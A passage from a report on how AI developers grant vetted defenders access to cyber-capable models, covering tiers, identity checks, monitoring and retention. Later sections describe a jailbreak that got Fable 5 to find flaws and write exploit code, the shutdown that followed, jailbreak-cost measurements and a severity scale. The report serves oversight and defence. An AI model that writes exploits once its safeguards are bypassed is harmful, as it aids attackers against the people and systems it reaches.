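The likely reason is that the same relaxation now gives users access to much more capability. Shortly before launching Blue, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its next model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult security challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. A background check that seemed adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be adequate for a much more capable model. If OpenAI accepts about as much risk from Blue customers as before, it has to give them a smaller share of what its best models can do.

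This leaves Blue customers to choose between a newer model that refuses and an older one that helps. The older model is probably good enough for reading logs or checking a patch. But open-weight models keep improving, and GLM-5.3 already beats GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. If OpenAI keeps Blue customers on older models, approval may eventually give them little that they couldn't get from an open-weight model.

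Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Until October its programme had a single level, which covered Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos went to members of Project Glasswing and a few other vetted organisations. Now even an individual researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2. She may not be able to use all of its abilities, because Anthropic can add a stronger model to a tier and tighten the safeguards around it. Tighter safeguards would be much harder to notice than a change to OpenAI's published list of models, so members should repeat their tests whenever Anthropic adds a model.

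Access also depends on which cloud service a team buys it through. On Amazon's Bedrock, Blue and Red customers get GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic offers its programme through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services but, for now, admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from its data retention rules.

Providers can also reduce access for individual users. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which in effect puts them in a tier below standard.

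### Access to results without access to the model

Many defenders want to know what is wrong with their software but don't need to prompt the model that finds the flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when users can prompt a model directly, because an attacker can then try to steer it towards harmful work. Giving users only a patch or an alert is safer because they have much less opportunity to do that.

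With Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, an employee of a company on the Enterprise plan chooses one of the company's repositories for Mythos 5.2 to scan. For each flaw, she gets the type of weakness, ratings of severity and confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve before anyone applies it. If she wants a model's help with the fix, she uses whichever Claude models her company already has. The company therefore benefits from Anthropic's strongest security model without joining the Cyber Verification Program.

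Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but an attacker could copy an open-source program into his own repository, scan it, and use the findings to decide where to attack. This probably adds little to what he could already do, since Anthropic lets anyone use recent Fable models to search source code for flaws. The main protection is that he can't then ask Claude Security to turn a finding into an exploit.

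OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, returns somewhat more. *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* explains that the scanner tests likely flaws in an isolated environment where practical. The user gets the relevant code, the test output, repair advice and a suggested patch. This helps an engineer decide whether a finding is real, but it would also help an attacker. The first scan of a large codebase can take several hours, and later scans focus on new changes. The plugin version can also sort a team's existing alerts without another scan.

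OpenAI packages much of this work in a Daybreak plugin for Codex, its coding agent. One part, Defense Factory, scans code and prepares patches on remote machines. OpenAI says users can also run scans inside Codex and keep the findings on their own computers. The plugin limits direct access to the model less strictly than Claude Security does, because anyone working in Codex can also type requests to a model, subject to their account's safeguards.

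Outside suppliers can also pass on results, and Anthropic distinguishes two ways of doing so. In a managed service, the supplier's staff operate the model and send the customer finished work that they have reviewed. In a constrained product, the customer uses software that runs the model in the background, but can't direct the model or see its raw answers. For example, a repair tool might return only a list of patches. OpenAI's partner programme has the same two forms. Partners' products give customers what OpenAI calls "curated outputs", and in partners' services, trained staff operate the model.

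These arrangements let a developer vet one supplier instead of thousands of customers, so the developer can reach defenders who would never apply for a tier themselves. They also concentrate risk, because an attacker who broke into a large supplier's account might gain access to a permissive model and a list of unpatched vulnerabilities in many customers' systems.

Giving users only the results is enough when the supplier can decide in advance what the output should look like. That is rarely possible in incident response, because each question depends on the answer to the last one. Hugging Face's responders had to work out which of an intruder's actions were decoys, which they could not have done with a code scanner. Similarly, a penetration tester tries something on a running system and uses the result to decide what to do next.

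A code scan also misses many of the weaknesses that attackers use. Most of the common ways into a network that Saxe lists, such as exposed administration pages, are faults in how an organisation has set up its systems, so they don't appear in source code. Medical devices are another gap, because hospitals seldom have their source code. A managed service can cover more of this work, since an expert directs the model, but the hospital has to hand over sensitive data.

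### Five applicants

Five invented applicants show how the rules work. All are honest, and the table assumes that each meets the security requirements.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital security team of six | Defense Access | Blue |
| Lone bug hunter | Defense Access, as an individual | Blue, as an individual |
| Testing firm with 100 testers | Red Team Access for up to 75 users, plus approval as a managed service | Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
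| Power-grid test team of twelve | Specialized Access | Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Start-up selling a code scanner | Defense Access, then approval for the scanner as a constrained product | Partner programme |

Both schemes suit the hospital team. Their entry levels cover its usual tasks of reading logs, studying malware and deciding which flaws to fix first. A two-day wait for approval is reasonable, provided the team applies before it needs help.

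It is less clear which tier covers proving that a flaw exists. Defense Access allows the hospital's engineer to validate vulnerabilities, but Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access. Her proof that the booking software exposes patients' records is a simple exploit, so she will have to try it to find out whether Anthropic's safeguards treat it as validation.

On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user, so a hospital that shares one account among its departments would also give payroll staff access to the security capabilities. It would do better to put the security team on an API account or an Enterprise plan, where an administrator can choose who gets access.

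Cost may be a smaller obstacle than staffing. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and its *Daybreak* invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure operators and others to register their interest. The offer also includes training and technical support, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. That support may be more useful to a team of six than the credits. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program sends engineers to work on site, but it starts with the equipment used for power, water and transport.

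The bug hunter earns rewards, called bounties, for finding and reporting flaws in companies' products. Anthropic explicitly admits bug hunters to Defense Access and permits independent bounty work. On its Pro plan, however, she has to buy extra credits to use Mythos. At Anthropic's list price, a long search in which Mythos 5.2 reads five million tokens and writes half a million would cost her $60, even if it found nothing.

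Her bigger problem is getting help to show what an attacker could do with a flaw, which a bounty often requires. Both companies reserve their most permissive help with exploits for organisations, however skilled an individual may be. OpenAI's rules also leave her with standard safeguards on Astra and GPT-6.2, because she has no employer whose Red approval she could share. She might be able to set up a company and apply to Anthropic again, since it accepts recent public credit for finding a vulnerability as one form of evidence from a testing firm. If that works, her access depends more on her legal status than on her ability, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

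The testing firm does the work that Red Team Access is for, but it has more people than the limit of 75 allows. Account administrators count towards that limit, so if three of them do no testing, only 72 of the firm's 100 testers can have access. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. It could give the other 28 testers Defense Access, which has no default limit, and have them sort findings and check repairs, but this would restrict the jobs it could assign to them.

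The firm needs a second approval from Anthropic because work for clients counts as external use. As a managed service, it can give clients reviewed reports but can't let them prompt the model. Each service needs its own application, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week. Red Team applications currently take longer to review than Anthropic's two-week target, so the firm shouldn't promise a client access by a certain date.

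OpenAI states no limit on users, which suits the firm better, but its rules on client work are less clear. It permits customers to use Daybreak on systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation to test them. It also says Daybreak is for internal use only and directs anyone with customer-facing work to the partner programme. An authorised penetration test is therefore permitted, but the internal-use restriction might cover a report to a paying client. The firm should get a written answer from OpenAI before it starts.

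The power-grid team tests the systems that control electricity supply. Anthropic names power grids as an example of work for Specialized Access, and the team's twelve people are within the limit of 25. To qualify, the team must also show that it has permission to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. The easiest way to explain those limits would be to use Red Team Access first and record what the safeguards block. Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application.

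Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target for how long that takes. This may suit an American operator, but one in another country might be reluctant to describe its most sensitive testing to a foreign government, and Anthropic has no other tier that covers that testing.

The ban on causing physical damage is another difficulty, because the team's most important question may be whether an intruder could wreck equipment. The team could study that on a replica, but Anthropic doesn't say whether its safeguards would distinguish a replica from a working substation. OpenAI has no tier for infrastructure, so the team would have to apply for Red and then compete with software companies for early access to GPT-6 Cyber. Johnson reports that OpenAI has partnered with Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial equipment, which might eventually give the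 team another route.

The start-up fits the tiers worst, because both companies restrict what their approved customers may sell. Anthropic would first have to approve the start-up for internal use and then approve the scanner separately. If both reviews met their target times, this would take less than two weeks. The scanner could return flaws and suggested repairs, but it couldn't include a chat window for customers to question the model, because Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for such products. A company selling automatic penetration tests couldn't currently get its product approved, since product approval covers only defensive work under Defense Access.

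OpenAI doesn't allow the start-up to put Blue or Red behind its product. The start-up can ask to join the partner programme, but OpenAI doesn't promise admission or a date, so the start-up can't plan a launch around it. Both developers also sell their own scanners, so the start-up would depend on a competitor for its best model, and that competitor could refuse access or withdraw it later. A sensible precaution would be to build a product that can also run on an open-weight model, even if that model finds fewer flaws.

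## Verifying applicants and monitoring approved users

Anthropic and OpenAI follow roughly the same procedure for relaxing a model's safeguards. An applicant proves who she is, shows that she does security work, and promises to protect her account. The developer then gives access to particular people or projects, monitors what they do with it, and narrows or withdraws it if something goes wrong. None of these steps shows whether a system's owner has agreed to a particular test.

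### Proving identity

Anthropic checks identities through an outside company, Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an applicant needs a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital IDs don't count. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

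OpenAI admits individuals only if they are at least 18. They need a paid plan and a well-protected account before they can start the identity check. If the check fails, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the result or explain the reason for it.

An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and it gives investigators an initial lead after an attack. It doesn't show what an applicant intends to do, so a thief with a clean record and a valid passport passes as easily as a hospital engineer.

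Honest users can also lose access because of errors in the checks. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts the fault affected. It apologised, but those users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

Some applicants object to submitting a selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that the system turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry and compares it with their identity document. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and reversed the decision after users complained. Security researchers probably object more strongly than most people, since many of them publish under pseudonyms to avoid retaliation from the criminals they study.

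### Showing relevant work

For Defense Access, Anthropic asks applicants only to describe their security work. It wants much more from anyone applying for Red Team Access:

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year; the team's name, leader and rough size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and one sign of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report |
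| Testing firm | One of these: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the incident response association FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year |
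| Government red team | The same team details, confirmation and sign of skill as an in-house team, but no proof of a security programme |

CVE numbers identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, and a CVE credit names whoever found one. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and it warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A hospital can't apply on behalf of its outside testers, whose firm has to apply itself.

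These rules should stop a criminal who registered a fake testing company last month. A patient criminal could wait a year, but would find it harder to get certified testers and a real client. The CVE credit looks like the weakest item on the list. It doesn't show that an applicant is honest, and a single credit shows less skill than it used to because models have made flaws much easier to find.

Applicants' confirmation that their tests are authorised covers the right issue, but it is a general promise made once. Anthropic doesn't ask for the owner's consent each time a team starts a test, and checking thousands of contracts would be impractical.

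OpenAI's published criteria are less specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned uses, and it weighs identity, risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An applicant can tell from Anthropic's list whether she has a reasonable chance, which would be much harder to judge from OpenAI's criteria.

### Protecting the account

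An honest applicant's account is still worth stealing, so both developers make rules about how approved users log in.

| User | Sign-in | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access, before 15 December 2026 | Multi-factor authentication of any kind | API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Anthropic Defense Access, from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | No static or long-lived API keys |
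| Anthropic Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant | Company accounts and devices, control over outgoing network traffic, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant, through single sign-on | As for Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| OpenAI, individuals | Two secure methods, at least one of them a physical security key | Advanced Account Security |
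| OpenAI, organisations | May attest to phishing-resistant single sign-on | For GPT-6 Cyber, requests only from listed network addresses |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If the second proof is a code, a fake login page can capture both. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, respond only to the genuine site, so a fake page cannot obtain a usable second proof.

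An API key is a secret string that a program uses instead of logging in, and anyone who copies it can use it too. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with the method in its *Workload Identity Federation*. The program proves its identity through a service the organisation already runs, such as Microsoft Entra, and receives a token that expires within minutes. Open-source maintainers can use GitHub Actions for this, which many already have. Teams whose tools rely on API keys should update those tools before 15 December, when Defense Access stops accepting the keys.

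Applicants to Anthropic's Red Team tier attest that they replace keys every seven days, but those who use the tier through Anthropic's own Console must turn keys off completely. The Console enforces this by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. Anthropic relies on the organisation's attestation for other requirements, such as background checks.

OpenAI's rules for individuals are unusually strict. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that turns off passwords and account recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions and alerts the user to new logins. OpenAI first required this setting in June, for individuals who used its most permissive models, and gave all existing individual members until 1 October to comply. OpenAI's hardware rule excludes passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager, because the company wants a credential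 that nobody can copy off the device.

The same strictness can lock out the rightful owner. A user who loses all her sign-in methods needs a recovery key and then has to wait 48 hours. If she has also lost her recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently. A user without a qualifying key can also lose Daybreak approval and has to verify her identity again, with no guarantee that the approval will be restored. A bug hunter who depends on Blue should therefore register two physical keys and keep one somewhere safe.

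Strong logins do little against an attacker who already controls an approved user's computer, because the attacker can work inside a session the user has opened. They also protect only the customer's side. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's response, which confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Anthropic added that it had no evidence of access beyond that supplier or of any effect on its core systems. It doesn't seem to have published its conclusions. If the report was accurate, Anthropic's current requirements for applicants would not have prevented the access, because the weak point was on the developer's side.

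### Granting access to named people and projects

Approval covers an organisation, but most of its staff shouldn't have access. Anthropic advises customers to treat this access like any other privileged access and to give each team the lowest tier that lets it do its job. In the two upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on a company's default API project, where the company's other traffic is likely to end up.

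Restricting access to named users limits the damage from a stolen account, since most accounts at a customer company don't have the extra abilities. It also makes access harder to pass on. Both providers forbid customers to share or sell access, and Anthropic can remove anyone who serves clients without approval. But login rules can't detect a named user who runs a stranger's request and sends back the answer.

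### Monitoring what approved users do

Anthropic relies partly on its 30-day store of prompts and answers to detect misuse after approval. Members of its programme must accept this retention unless they have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives examples of attacks that a single request wouldn't reveal. An attacker may test a safeguard hundreds of times, or divide an espionage campaign into tasks that each look innocent. Anthropic has also seen attempted misuse involving business customers' stolen credentials, which is difficult to detect without comparing an account's traffic with its normal behaviour.

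The comparison should work well for a hospital. If its account usually reads logs during the day and starts writing exploits at night, something is wrong. The comparison will work much less well for a testing firm, whose normal traffic consists of attacks on a different client every week.

Dishonest insiders are even harder to catch. A tester who attacks a clinic that never hired her uses her own login and laptop, and the same kind of prompts as on any other day. Background checks may exclude people with a record, but not someone who turns dishonest later. The tester's employer is in the best position to notice, because it has the contracts. It could list the systems each client has agreed to have tested, with dates, and regularly compare that list with the logs of what its staff asked the model to do.

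### Why defenders object to data retention

Security teams handle some of the most sensitive material an organisation has. Incident logs contain passwords and personal data, and scans produce lists of unpatched flaws. Hugging Face kept its incident logs in-house by using an open-weight model. A 30-day archive of many customers' unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for thieves or a foreign intelligence service.

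By default, Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, typically after an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

These protections probably work better for ordinary customers than for red teams. The automated systems look for exploits and malware, so a red team should expect Anthropic's reviewers to read some of its work and Anthropic to store some of it for longer than 30 days.

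### Exemptions and customer-held storage

Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) describes a temporary arrangement that lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or answers. Organisations with such an exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without retention. Anthropic decides who is eligible and may withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

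Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings straight to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though the cloud provider bills the customer for storage. At the start of December, the system was still not generally available.

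OpenAI took a similar approach with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. The records stay with the customer or are stored on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of each alert but not the content that triggered it. OpenAI now requires this system for any project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

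The two designs differ in who acts on a warning. Anthropic's sends it to the customer, which works well against stolen accounts and dishonest employees because an honest employer wants to catch both. It does much less about an organisation that is itself dishonest, and it isn't clear what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored a warning. OpenAI receives enough information to cut off a dishonest customer. But high-severity exploit development is routine for a red team, and OpenAI can't see whether the work behind an alert was authorised. A customer that wants to clear itself can choose to show OpenAI the content, so it may give up its privacy in the first serious dispute.

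Both systems are aimed at organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic already stores conversations on its consumer plans. A bug hunter with an ordinary subscription has to either trust the developer with whatever she finds or use an open-weight model.

### Narrowing or withdrawing access

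Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Organisations it rejects can reapply after seven days. OpenAI can also end access, and warns customers that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval.

Developers have good reason to want the power to suspend accounts without a hearing, since an attacker in a stolen account can do a lot of harm in an afternoon. But a wrongful suspension can also do harm, particularly during an incident. Monitoring makes this more likely, because a hospital fighting off an intruder will suddenly send the model large amounts of malware and attack commands, much as someone using a stolen account might. Neither company's published rules allow an appeal to anyone outside the company or set a deadline for deciding appeals. Narrowing access before suspending an account, for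 example by blocking exploit writing but allowing log analysis, would stop most of the danger and let the hospital keep working.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that frontier models help defenders only if their access is reliable and uninterrupted. A team can't guarantee its own access, which is another reason to keep a tested fallback.

### Small teams and volunteers

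The security requirements cost a bank very little because it already has single sign-on, managed laptops and staff to run them. A two-person testing firm may have to buy or set up most of these before it can apply for Red Team Access. Relaxing the rules for small firms would be risky, since poorly protected accounts are the easiest to steal. Developers could pay for the protection instead. OpenAI has done a little of this by arranging a discount on physical security keys.

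*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) explains why a software engineer in Estonia refused to apply for an exemption from Claude's safeguards. Claude had found a flaw in his company's product, but a safeguard then interrupted the work. To apply, he would have had to wait days, show his ID and give up any exemption from data retention. He instead used GLM-5.3 on European servers to prove the flaw, fix it and check the repair.

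He is partly right about retention. An organisation whose retention exemption covers the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption in the programme, but one whose exemption covers only other Claude models has to accept retention to take part. His other complaints are fair too. A product engineer who deals with security a few times a year gets little from a background procedure designed for specialists, and he had a capable alternative that required nothing from him. If many people make the same choice, the checks will mostly collect information about defenders willing to put up with them.

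### Foreign organisations and military suppliers

In October Anthropic listed several reasons for refusing an organisation. The company considers the nature of the organisation's work and whether Anthropic can verify it, the legal environment, and the risk that somebody might divert the model to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

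Compelled access is the hardest of these risks to check for, because even an honest company with excellent security must obey if its government can legally order it to run the model on a target. Monitoring might reveal such use, but the company might have to keep the order secret. So a developer can do little except refuse applicants from places where it thinks such orders are likely. That means refusing a hospital in such a country as well as a front for its intelligence service, whatever the hospital does to qualify.

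Caution about military suppliers makes sense for similar reasons, because those customers have a use for exploits and can keep that use secret. But many such firms spend their time defending government networks, which foreign states constantly attack. Anthropic doesn't exclude the sector completely. It accepts applications from government red teams, and NATO joined Project Glasswing.

Organisations outside the United States face a further difficulty in reaching the top tier, Specialized Access. The US government helps review new applicants, whereas Glasswing members moved into the tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself, and most were American, so its early choices still affect who has the widest permissions. Anthropic is working with the US government to admit more organisations, including some abroad. OpenAI's Daybreak isn't available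 in every region.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Europe's experience shows how much access decisions can matter. Mythos Preview had found flaws in software that European banks rely on, but no EU institution could see the findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* (2026) reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access, and that Commission officials flew to San Francisco to request it. The EU's AI Act regulates how companies offer models in Europe, but the EU can't use it to force an American company to share one.

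Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model in late May. The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic was worried about misuse, and the Europeans had to worry about exposing their networks to a foreign company.

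US export controls on Mythos 5 caused further delay, and after they ended on 30 June the model was at first available only to approved American organisations. ENISA was finally testing it in September, for defensive use only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA didn't get the newer version, 5.1, and that, according to an insider, Britain's AI Security Institute didn't either. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, so ENISA had missed most of the head start that Glasswing gave its first partners.

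OpenAI used the dispute to present itself as the more open company. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with the EU, offered the Commission access to a new model and began contacting member states. He told IAPP that the aim was to ensure European institutions and utilities "are properly defended". The offer was useful, but an American company would still decide whom to help.

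### Who should choose

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described in June how organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws and build products that its rivals can't match. Axios also said that selective access lets the developers earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers. OpenAI had objected to picking winners and losers, but assessing how much an applicant could strengthen the security ecosystem requires it to do some of that.

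The developers' case for choosing who gets access is mostly practical. They run the models, can see misuse, and can cut off an account in minutes. No public body is currently set up to do this. Anthropic has also become more open about how it chooses. In April it selected partners by its own judgement of their importance, and by October it was accepting applications under published rules. Those rules still leave a lot to discretion, particularly for applicants abroad.

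The European Commission accepts that safety may justify restricting access. In its July action plan, however, it complains that access depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" (quoted in The Record), and Euronews (2026) reports its view that the selection of early users often lacks transparency. The Commission and ENISA promised a blueprint by the end of 2026 to help European organisations get access. The European Commission (2026) also lists secure testing environments for 2027.

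The blueprint has no legal force, so it can't require Anthropic or OpenAI to admit anyone. It could still help if it led to a shared European check of identity, skill and security that American developers agreed to accept. A hospital in Tallinn could then pass the check once, with an authority that knows it, and developers would have less reason to refuse applicants because they are hard to verify from California. A shared check wouldn't protect European users from another American export order. BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral started work on a European alternative to Mythos during the negotiations, and they planned to continue after ENISA got its access.

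## Responding when safeguards are bypassed

A jailbreak led to the export order that delayed ENISA's access to Mythos 5. Amazon researchers got past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and Amazon told the White House about it. About a day later, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

More bypasses will follow, whatever developers do. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. His proof doesn't establish how much skill and money a bypass takes, and developers can greatly increase both. They also need to know how serious a bypass has to be before they retrain a classifier, restrict users or withdraw a model. In June, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way of deciding this.

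### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody objected. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations had also helped Anthropic's staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

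On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit that vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) found it unclear whether Amazon had run the tests for that reason or on its own initiative. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious commercial reason to get the model withdrawn.

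Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Around 1 p.m. in Washington they gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

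The two sides describe that day differently. David Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the directive didn't explain the danger. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have refused to withdraw a model over a fault it considered trivial, and officials may never have explained why they disagreed.

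Semafor reported another possible reason. The government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August, describes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was distillation. This doesn't rule out the suspected use, because Anthropic published only its most notable cases.

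On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after CAISI reviewed the safeguards, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

Defenders also lost access. Nobody had reported a bypass of Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but American partners lost access to it for two weeks and foreign partners for longer. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been using Fable 5 before it went offline.

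### What the fix achieved

Weaker public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic then checked whether they could also write the exploit demonstration, and all eight models it listed could, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

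The comparison is strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the safeguards had worked as intended. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case of routine defensive work, within the safety margin. But its list for Fable 5 puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which Anthropic intends to block, and its 12 June statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

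Officials also had some reason to worry because a minor bypass can grow into a serious one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an example from Anthropic's launch documents. Within hours, testers at AISI found a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked for single exchanges, and within days they had extended it to long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

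To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques. An attacker can also try more than once. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, independently of each other, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That many similar attempts from one account should also be easy to notice.

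Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, so the trade-off is hard to judge. The benefit was probably small, because an attacker could get the same help from Opus 4.8 or by downloading Kimi K2.7. The classifier mainly helped to end the suspension, and programmers had more harmless requests blocked until Anthropic refined its safeguards in later versions.

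An outside test in July suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were better than most. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI could not reliably jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. An administration official had told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That reasoning does not account for safeguards. A criminal may get more use from a slightly weaker model that anyone can jailbreak for $300 than from a stronger one that almost nobody can jailbreak.

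Withstanding one test doesn't mean a model will stay safe for long. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, its chief executive and a colleague mentioned that a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The person assessing a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

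| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond tools that are already available | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level results, or a big saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
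| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation, or the reverse, because the first concerns skill in security and the second concerns skill in using language models. For example, a jailbreak that only an expert prompter can reproduce might produce an exploit that no one on the attacker's team could write.

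The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

The assessor may raise the computed level but never lower it, which stops a developer from reducing a level it finds embarrassing. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a weakness that will take a long time to fix. Or it may become more serious when combined with other known bypasses.

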